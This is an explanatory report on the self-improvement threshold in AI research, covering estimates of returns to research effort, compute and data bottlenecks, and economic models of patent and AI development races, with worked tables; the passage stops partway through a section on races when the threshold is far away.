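# Racing when no one knows how close the self-improvement threshold is

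## The threshold, the race and what the racers do not know

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Research usually gets harder as a field advances, because people make the easy discoveries first. The self-improvement threshold is the point past which each gain in AI research ability speeds up further research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Past it, progress could accelerate until years of advances happen in months or less, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. AI companies and governments are competing to build stronger systems without knowing how near this threshold is, or whether it exists.

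### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good wanted this soon, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Later quotations often drop that condition, though a book extract on Gizmodo keeps it.

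Writers have since used the term "recursive self-improvement" in incompatible ways. A research note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests how capable AI systems are, lists some of them. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and wrote that no one had yet built one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term more broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

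The broad sense suits a race that is already under way, because the companies already have research organisations in which AI does a growing share of the work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as a property of the whole organisation, including its human researchers, computers and testing procedures, rather than of any single program. AI's share of the work is rising quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that at Anthropic, AI completed 1 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. They concentrate on software because a laboratory can use an improved program in its research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

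### The threshold and the returns to research effort

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a machine may design a better machine without setting off an explosion. The improvements may shrink from one generation to the next, or the work may stall for lack of something that intelligence cannot quickly supply, such as computing power for experiments.

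*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the resulting question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose after each adjustment and then flattened out. At k = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes and would have kept doubling. Yudkowsky did not offer this as evidence that AI behaves like uranium. Fermi had also calculated beforehand that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, whereas AI developers have no comparable calculation.

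They do have a candidate for the number. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used the returns to research effort, r. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Then r is the number of times the software doubles in quality each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is

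length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The top of the fraction is the growth in difficulty, or how many times more research each doubling needs than the one before. The 2 at the bottom is the growth in the workforce, since software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the arithmetic is as follows.

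| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 30, 36, 42, 50, 60 |
| 1 | the same length | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 |

In the table, an r of 0.8 means that progress slows over time, but the software would still improve about a hundredfold in the first year. At r = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than five months, which is physically impossible. Chan and colleagues therefore note that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress runs into computational and physical limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape, but say that nobody knows where the bend comes for automated AI research. The formula also ignores duplicated effort among researchers working at the same time. Accounting for it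 would bring both outer cases closer to the middle one.

Published central estimates of r are above 1, with ranges that extend well below it. But r describes a world in which AI already does all the research. For the partly automated present, Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test, which is whether a 1 percent improvement in the stock of algorithms raises the pace of new algorithmic discovery by more than 1 percent when human labour and computing power are held fixed. By their rough calculation it does not yet, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

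### Racing, pacing and shared danger

AI developers in a race trade off speed against safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes this trade-off in terms of chips. A company can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or study how to keep models safe, but a chip used for one task is not available for the others. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means limiting capability to what safety work can support. The company that arrives first improves its odds of winning the commercial prize and keeps that gain for itself, while a catastrophe would destroy every company's stake. Each company therefore has a reason to count only part of the danger that its own speed creates.

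Economists express that danger as a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next stretch of time, given that it has not happened yet. An old boiler may have a 1 percent chance of failing this month. If that rate holds for a year, the chance of a breakdown is about 11 percent rather than 12, because the boiler can fail in a given month only if it survived the earlier ones. AI may carry two kinds of hazard. In Gan's model, using a dangerous system adds risk with every month that passes, while training a stronger one adds risk with every unit of capability gained. Going slowly gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also adds months of risk at each level. Which effect is larger depends on how fast safety research advances.

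The other term race models rely on is equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. At a concert where everyone in front is standing, nobody gains by sitting down, although the whole audience would see just as well if everyone sat. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount an exchange between two AI executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. When each side will stop only if the other does, stopping together can be an equilibrium, but so can continuing to race if neither side would notice in time that the other had stopped.

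### Finish line or disaster line

Models of the race differ on what happens to whoever reaches the threshold first. Some treat it as a finish line, where the first to cross wins. Amodei has expressed this view, saying that because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Ord explains how this could happen. A rival three months behind today trails by three months' worth of progress. If progress then ran ten times faster, the same three months would bring two and a half years of advances at the old pace, and the rival might never catch up.

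In other models, crossing the threshold causes a disaster that harms all racers, including those far behind. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that, by advancing their technology, risk triggering an event that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. Firms that stop advancing can keep earning from what they have already built at no further risk. This is mathematically equivalent to a disaster that strikes at a fixed level of capability that neither firm knows. Only the leader's level determines whether the disaster strikes, though how close the follower is greatly affects the leader's profits.

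Evidence that the line is close gives a racer who believes it is a finish line a reason to spend more on speed, especially when two rivals are level, but it gives one who believes it is a disaster line a reason to stop, at least if they expect the other racer to stop too. Real companies and governments probably believe in some mixture of the two. Gan's model, for example, includes both a prize for early arrival and a hazard that everyone shares. A result that holds for one kind of line need not hold for the other.

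### Four unknowns

Discussions of how near the threshold is tend to run together several kinds of ignorance.

There may be no threshold to cross. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, millions of automated researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. In that case, Whitfill and Wu's limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments must grow in this way.

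In Burtsev's model, the self-improvement threshold, if one exists, is a balance between how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, how much of that gain survives review, testing and deployment, and how fast the remaining problems get harder. Burtsev argues that it is a mistake to place the threshold at some level of machine intelligence. A company could cross it by clearing a backlog in code review, without improving its best model. Several companies that copy one another's advances could also cross it together, even if each would stay below it alone.

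A developer may also misjudge how far its own systems are from the threshold. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory that has just crossed it looks at first like one that is merely speeding up, while a laboratory with ample money and hardware can advance very fast without having crossed. The slope of a benchmark chart therefore can't show whether a laboratory has crossed. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that would help, including the true growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies, the split of research budgets between people and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Most of these figures exist only within the companies, which use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them.

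The remaining unknown is the position of rivals, and it is the one they have most reason to hide. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can keep new capabilities secret until release. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Inspection could in principle remove this unknown but not the others. Two companies that opened their laboratories to each other would learn which was ahead, but not how far either was from the threshold.

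### What the evidence has to answer

Gan judges whether racers run too hard while the threshold is still far away by comparing their pace with the one the same companies would choose if a single rule bound them all. This test is lenient because it leaves out losses to everyone who does not own a stake in the race.

Racers may not be able to tell when caution becomes urgent, and Gan's illustrative scenario shows why timing could matter. The scenario runs for 18 months at full speed, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The halfway point in capability comes only after about 15 months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months. Under these assumptions, which are not forecasts, a company that waited for unmistakable acceleration before slowing down would have used up most of its time.

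A reliable measure of the distance to the threshold would help a cautious developer decide when to slow down, but it would also help a developer who wants to get there first decide when to speed up.

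## Estimates of where runaway improvement would begin

Nobody can observe the self-improvement threshold directly, so researchers estimate how strong the feedback loop is. More capable AI adds to a company's research effort, which makes its algorithms more efficient, which in turn makes the next AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues assign each of these three links a number, the percentage gain in output for each 1 percent gain in input, and multiply the numbers. If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

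They had data for two of the links. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given standard) both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency rose about in proportion to inputs. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that pools many benchmarks. They had almost no data for the link from capability back to research effort, so they calculated how strong it would need to be. Each point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

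The real gain seems to have been smaller. Claude models gained 16 points after February 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which comes to 9 percent a point. The engineers very likely overestimated, but 9 percent is an average, and the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. The 15 percent requirement is no more certain, because it depends on efficiency tripling each year. Other estimates in the paper range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times for the whole training process. With the tenfold figure and nothing else changed, the requirement drops to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be past the threshold. In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose".

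Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could weaken the loop: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time. Published estimates disagree largely because they account for different frictions.

### Diminishing returns

AI that matched expert researchers would add an enormous workforce at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. Such a workforce would quickly use up the easy discoveries, so whether improvement became runaway would depend heavily on r, the returns to research effort.

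Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from past human research. They used the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models as a proxy for research effort, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, while the ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

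Paper counts are a crude measure. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision work that contributed much to residual connections, a design feature of language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Those inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just under 1. However, this measure leaves out academic research. Academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

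Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from the three fields to project what would happen if AI did all the research. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Under their projection, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times faster than today.

That result assumes that r stays constant while software becomes about 500 times more efficient, and that nothing else slows progress. It also relies on fitted numbers that imply doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate that effect well on its own, though they hope r is more reliable. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the pace, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months with the same r.

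### Compute and data

An automated workforce could multiply while the number of chips available for experiments stayed the same. Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for this. Compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so they give it two thirds of the weight in producing research and give labour the other third. This divides every estimate of r by three and brings all the central estimates below 1.

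The shortage would be less severe if good thinking could replace experiments. To find out whether it can, Whitfill and Wu studied how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company swaps one input for another when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute, but if it is below 1, the supply of compute eventually limits research however many researchers there are.

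Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an estimate of 2.58, meaning that researchers can easily replace compute. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically no different from zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If the first estimate is right, the usual test of whether r is above 1 applies. If the second is right, software progress could explode only if it would have exploded with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

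So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, where research received a third as much as training. They applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent, though the two figures may not divide the budget in the same way. Assuming a constant ratio weakens the second result most, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company could run over the decade.

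A compute shortage could also prevent an explosion but still allow a very large speed-up. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula in which labour can only partly replace compute. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would still make software progress about 30 times faster. A thirtyfold speed-up that later levelled off might matter almost as much to companies in a race as an explosion would.

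Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research also allows quick checks, while checking results in biology often requires slow and costly work in the physical world. An acceleration might therefore begin in a narrow set of skills. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI gets better and better at improving algorithms while its usefulness to the wider economy grows at an ordinary pace.

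### Tasks that resist automation

Measuring research effort as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would plausibly do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

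Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of improvement. Gains in capability let AI do a larger share of research tasks, and gains in efficiency let the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both kinds of improvement.

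For capability, Tadepalli relies on METR's finding that the length of software and research tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. This gives a return of 3.45, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that repeatedly sampled each uncertain input, 49 percent of draws led to an explosion. Much of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate at which efficiency improves. No draws in the slowest fifth of rates led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so 49 percent is probably too high.

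The table puts the main estimates on a common scale, on which 1 is the threshold.

| Estimate | Central value | Range | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, from paper counts | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 | AI does all the research and compute never runs short |
| Ho and Whitfill, corrected for compute | 0.4 to 0.6 | none given | AI does all the research and labour gets one third of the weight |
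| Cunningham and colleagues | about 0.6 | none given | The loop is as strong as its average since early 2025 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Past trends hold and compute for experiments never runs short |

Uneven automation could also produce a burst of progress that dies out. Suppose that two parts of the training process each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost none. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, and then progress stalls until AI can speed up the other part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. A company whose AI was still working through the tasks within its reach could easily mistake the resulting gains for the start of runaway improvement.

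### Steps that take time

Large training runs can take three months or more, and a better AI can't help build its successor until it exists. Ord calls the time each round of the loop takes the "generation time", and shows that it determines what kind of explosion is possible. In many models, capability becomes infinite by a definite date if r is above 1, but Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

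Even with a fixed generation time, growth can be faster than any exponential. For example, a new generation might arrive every three months, with the improvement factor doubling each time, so that the first is 2 times better than its predecessor, the next 4 times, then 8, then 16. After a year, AI would be 1,024 times better than at the start, but capability would never become infinite. The standard equations don't include this middle case, because any growth in them that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

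Ord thinks such growth would most likely end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. Chan and colleagues mention two ways to shorten it, improving one model repeatedly after its main training run and making training more efficient, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

Ord also notes that many recent models describe an explosion of labour, in which AI becomes cheaper to run, and so more numerous, without becoming more intelligent. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because automated researchers could also work on making AI smarter whenever that would achieve more.

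### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev combines the frictions in a reproduction number, similar to the number that epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person goes on to infect. In simplified form, the model is

pace of progress = baseline research effort × ease of the next advance × boost from AI

Now raise AI's research capability by one small step. The boost would grow by some percentage, a, if every benefit got through. Only a fraction, χ, survives review, testing and deployment, so the realised gain is χ times a. Meanwhile the next advance becomes harder to make by some percentage, σ. The pace rises if the realised gain is larger than the added difficulty, which gives the condition

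R = χa ÷ σ > 1

If a step could raise research productivity by 3 percent, half of that gain takes effect, and research becomes 1 percent harder, then R is 1.5. If a testing backlog means only a quarter of the gain takes effect, R is 0.75 and the gain fades.

R compares rates of change, so the threshold is not a level of intelligence. Baseline research effort speeds up the gain and the added difficulty equally, so it does not appear in R. R can fall back below 1 as good ideas run out, which would end the explosion.

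By the same formula, a company could cross the threshold before anyone sees acceleration. Just above R = 1, a small extra gain in capability compounds very slowly. Suppose that rising difficulty alone would erase about 63 percent of such a gain in a year, and that an improvement takes six months to feed back through a successor system. At R = 1.05, the gain would grow by about 3 percent a year, far too little to notice on a benchmark. The six-month delay also limits growth in the later stages. At R = 1.5, the gain could grow by at most half in each cycle, however much money the company spent.

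A group of laboratories can cross the threshold together even when none has crossed it alone, because improvements spread between them as companies hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and reuse software. Suppose that each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and that improvements from the other add 0.4. Burtsev's method gives the pair a joint R of 1.1, yet a laboratory that measured only its own loop would seem safely below the threshold. Stopping the flow of improvements in just one direction would return the joint R to 0.7, so secrecy could in principle hold off an explosion, though it could also conceal one.

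All the values in these examples are invented. Burtsev's simulations are also illustrations, not forecasts. Existing tests of AI research skill do not yet show how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research. The nearest thing to a measured R is about 0.6, from Cunningham and colleagues, who use a closely related condition.

### New evidence on each link

None of these estimates takes account of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found that AI progress there had roughly doubled in speed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) finds strong support in the assessment for the conclusion that AI will soon do all AI research, and moderate support for the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating once it does.

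The biggest change concerns how capability translates into research labour, on which Cunningham and colleagues had very little data. Quality-adjusted research labour grew quickly while AI's score on the capabilities index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. Davidson had expected a rise of that size to add much less labour.

A compute shortage would appear in the next link, from research labour to total research effort. Progress at Anthropic sped up although growth in its training compute did not. That counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. Davidson finds a more moderate view more plausible, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. A twofold speed-up is too small to test that view.

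Davidson also slightly raises the estimate for the last link, from research effort to capability, because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. The two adjustments are connected, because someone who doubts that AI supplied much of the extra labour must explain the faster progress by a higher return on research effort or by faster growth in hiring or in compute for experiments. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way".

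### Extrapolating from human research

Nearly all the data behind these estimates come from a time when humans did most of the research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. Ho and Whitfill use a growth model that economists designed for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. An explosion would multiply the research workforce by a thousand or more within a few years. The model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

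Human researchers also had a rapidly growing supply of chips, so an estimate of r based on those years may include gains that came from the chips rather than the researchers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones, so its discovery would have been worth much less if compute had not grown. Chan and colleagues therefore expect existing estimates of r to be too high for a world in which compute is fixed or grows slowly.

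Other errors have the opposite effect, making the threshold seem further away than it is. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run. They may also undervalue intelligence, if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can. Nobody knows the size of all these errors well enough to say whether the estimates are too early or too late overall.

Even if a company knew r exactly, it would not know how much time it had, because r does not show when AI will take over the research. The quantity R and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues apply to partly automated research, so they come closer to measuring the distance to the threshold. But both depend on how fast the loop is strengthening, and there are only a few data points on that.

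Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on old data can add little, and propose experiments instead. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI agents in place of the human teams, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. But testing whether a discovery still works at the scale of the largest models requires a training run of that size, and few organisations outside the race can afford one.

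## Models of races in which discovery comes at random

A company that cannot calculate when a breakthrough will come can still decide how much to spend on pursuing one. Economists have studied that decision since the late 1970s, usually with patents in mind. In their models, several firms pursue the same discovery, and the race ends when one of them makes it and takes the prize. The more a firm spends, the higher its hazard rate, which here measures the chance of a discovery rather than of a disaster. The firm that spends the most is the most likely to win, but the timing is random and a rival may get there first.

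### When firms pay and whether they can change their plans

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm makes a single payment at the start, which permanently fixes its hazard rate. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning but not the cost of its investment, so each firm spends less. The discovery still comes sooner on average because more firms are looking for it. But each firm spends more than would be best for all of them together, and too many firms enter the race.

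Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, used a similar model and also looked at how much risk firms take in their research. They found that competition can make research faster than is best for society, while firms remain too reluctant to try long shots.

Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) replaced Loury's single payment with a running cost that each firm pays until somebody wins. This change reverses Loury's result, and each firm responds to an extra rival by spending more. The rival still lowers a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens how long the firm expects to keep paying. AI companies have both kinds of cost. Money already spent on a data centre is gone whoever wins, while salaries and electricity bills stop when the project does.

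In all three models, a firm chooses its spending once and never revises it. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, kept the running cost but let firms change their effort with the date and with the knowledge each has built up. In equilibrium they ignore the knowledge and respond only to the date, working harder as time passes. They do so because Reinganum fixed the prize in present value, not because they are getting closer to the discovery. The prize's cash value grows at the rate of interest while the cash cost of a given effort stays the same, so effort becomes more worthwhile every year.

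Reinganum also let losers earn something by copying the winner. The more firms can earn by copying, the less effort they put in. In an example where copying earns as much as winning and all the firms share the market, each extra rival makes every firm work less.

### A race between two firms

Suppose that two firms compete for a prize of 1. One chooses a hazard rate of x per year and the other chooses y. A firm with hazard rate x pays a running cost of x²/2 per year, so each increase in speed costs more than the last. Both discount the future at 5 percent a year. The value of the race to the first firm is then

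V = (x − x²/2) ÷ (0.05 + x + y)

The numerator is the firm's expected winnings per year minus its costs. The denominator combines the discount rate with the chance per year that either firm ends the race.

The firm does best by raising x until a little more speed costs as much as it brings in. The cost of a little more speed is x. The benefit is 1 − V, because a winner collects the prize but no longer holds a stake in an unfinished race. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, derive this condition for any cost that rises ever more steeply with speed. When both firms follow it, x = y and the condition becomes

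1.5x² − 0.95x − 0.05 = 0

which gives x = 0.68. That is about a 49 percent chance of success within a year for each firm working alone.

A planner who ran both laboratories for their joint benefit would instead maximise the sum of the two stakes, (2x − x²) ÷ (0.05 + 2x). The best choice satisfies x² + 0.05x − 0.05 = 0, which gives x = 0.20.

| | Racing | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate of each laboratory, per year | 0.68 | 0.20 |
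| Average wait for the discovery | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Discounted value of the prize | 0.965 | 0.889 |
| Discounted spending by both | 0.329 | 0.089 |
| Net value to both | 0.636 | 0.800 |

Racing brings the prize forward by 21 months, which is worth 0.076, and costs an extra 0.240.

The excess arises because a firm that wins destroys its rival's stake and does not count the loss. Under the joint plan each firm's stake is worth 0.40. A firm that makes the discovery gains 0.60 and its rival loses 0.40, so together they gain 0.20. The planner raises each firm's speed until the marginal cost of speed is 0.20, but a firm acting alone counts only its own gain of 0.60 and goes faster. If its rival's speed stayed at 0.20, the firm would raise its own to 0.50. The rival's stake would then shrink from 0.40 to 0.24. With less to lose from ending the race, the rival would raise its speed to 0.63.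 The firms keep adjusting until both reach a speed of 0.68.

Impatience explains very little of this. With no discounting, a later payoff would be worth as much as an earlier one, so the joint plan would be to go as slowly as possible, yet the racers would still choose 0.67. A firm with no rival would choose 0.27 at the original 5 percent discount rate. If a third firm joined, all three would choose 0.80, consistent with Lee and Wilde's finding that each firm goes faster when it has more rivals.

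The joint plan maximises profits, so racing faster than the plan is not always bad for everyone else. Grossman and Shapiro note that the extra effort is a social waste if the prize equals the discovery's whole benefit to society. When consumers gain much more than the winner does, faster research may be worth its cost. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, models a market in which firms do too little research.

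### Discovery without memory

The two-firm example has a property that economists call memorylessness. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of no discovery by time t is e^(−ht). After t years of failure, the chance of at least s more is

e^(−h(t + s)) ÷ e^(−ht) = e^(−hs)

and t has dropped out. A person rolling a die for a six has the same chance on the twenty-first roll as on the first. The racers in the example expect to wait nine months when they start, and after five years without success they still expect to wait nine months.

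In these models, research that has not yet produced the discovery does not improve a firm's chances. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. A firm also never has a reason to speed up or slow down because the discovery is near, since the last day before success looks exactly like the first day of the project. A developer that planned to become cautious near the threshold would never receive a signal to do so, and no instrument could provide one, because there would be no distance to measure.

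AI development is not entirely memoryless, since capability has grown in steps that developers can measure, and earlier work clearly helps later work. But memorylessness may describe the search for the missing piece of a method better than it describes the steady growth of benchmark scores, because a laboratory could find that piece tomorrow or in ten years.

### Races with visible progress

Later models break the research into stages, so that a firm can be ahead or behind. Grossman and Shapiro use two stages, which they compare to research and development. Success in each stage comes at random, and each firm sees at once when its rival completes the first stage. The first firm to complete the second stage wins the prize.

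The hazard rates below follow from using the earlier example's costs, prize and discount rate in both stages. In the joint plan, each laboratory must still complete the first stage itself.

| Position | Racing | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | 0.36 each | 0.17 each |
| One firm a stage ahead | 0.43 for the leader, 0.25 for the follower | 0.26 for the leader, 0.06 for the follower |
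| Both in the second stage | 0.68 each | 0.20 each |

The follower eases off because catching up would only put it in an expensive contest between equals, worth 0.32 to it. The leader also works below full effort, since its rival cannot yet take the prize. If the follower does catch up, both speed up sharply, because the former leader now has more to lose and the former follower more to win. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations with many other values and usually saw the same pattern, although in a few cases a firm slowed down after taking the lead. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, likewise found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows.

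A follower may also give up. In the example, a fixed cost of just over 4 percent of the prize per year, on top of the cost of speed, is enough to make it quit. This possibility can make pooling early research less profitable than racing from the start, as happened in some of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations with small prizes or high fixed costs. Two firms that pool their first-stage work avoid duplicating it, but they are then certain to start the second stage tied, which is when the race is most expensive.

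When luck matters less, even a slight lead can decide the race. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race to a known finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival, and competition affects its behaviour in the first stage at most. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a tiny head start can also drive out a rival when discovery is random. In their model, a firm's hazard rate grows with its experience, and the project would be profitable for one firm but not for two. If both carry on, the leader is the first to reach the point where it can expect to break even against a rival that never quits. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower leaves at the start, even though it might have won.

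That argument depends on the follower having no way to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a follower may overtake through a lucky success in an early stage, or by making progress before its rival can see it. To study hidden progress, they let each firm stand still, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost, and each firm sees its rival's moves one period late. A firm that is one step behind sometimes advances two steps in the hope that the leader will advance only one, so the leader sometimes advances two as well. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then advances one step at a time. As the delay shrinks towards zero, firms compete only when they are level.

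Firms that fall behind in real industries often try to catch up. When the chipmaker Transmeta unveiled a power-saving processor in 2000, Intel promised to match it the following year. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) explains such cases with a model in which past research keeps adding to a firm's chance of discovery. The leader can rely partly on its existing knowledge and cut its spending, while the follower must make up the difference with new research. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, and total effort need not peak when the two are level.

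Leaders might not ease off in this way under recursive self-improvement. In Doraszelski's model, past knowledge adds to the chance of discovery but does not make current research more productive. An AI system that speeds up work on its successor does make current research more productive, which gives the leader a stronger reason to keep working.

### Racing while the line is far away

A memoryless race has no distance to the finish, but making the discovery harder has an effect similar to moving the finish farther away. Suppose that in the one-stage example, each unit of effort adds only a third or a tenth as much to the yearly chance of success, at the same cost.

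| Chance bought by a unit of effort | Average wait when racing | Average wait under the joint plan | Excess effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 9 months | 2.5 years | 241 percent |
| One third as much | 5.9 years | 9.3 years | 58 percent |
| One tenth as much | 54 years | 59 years | 9 percent |

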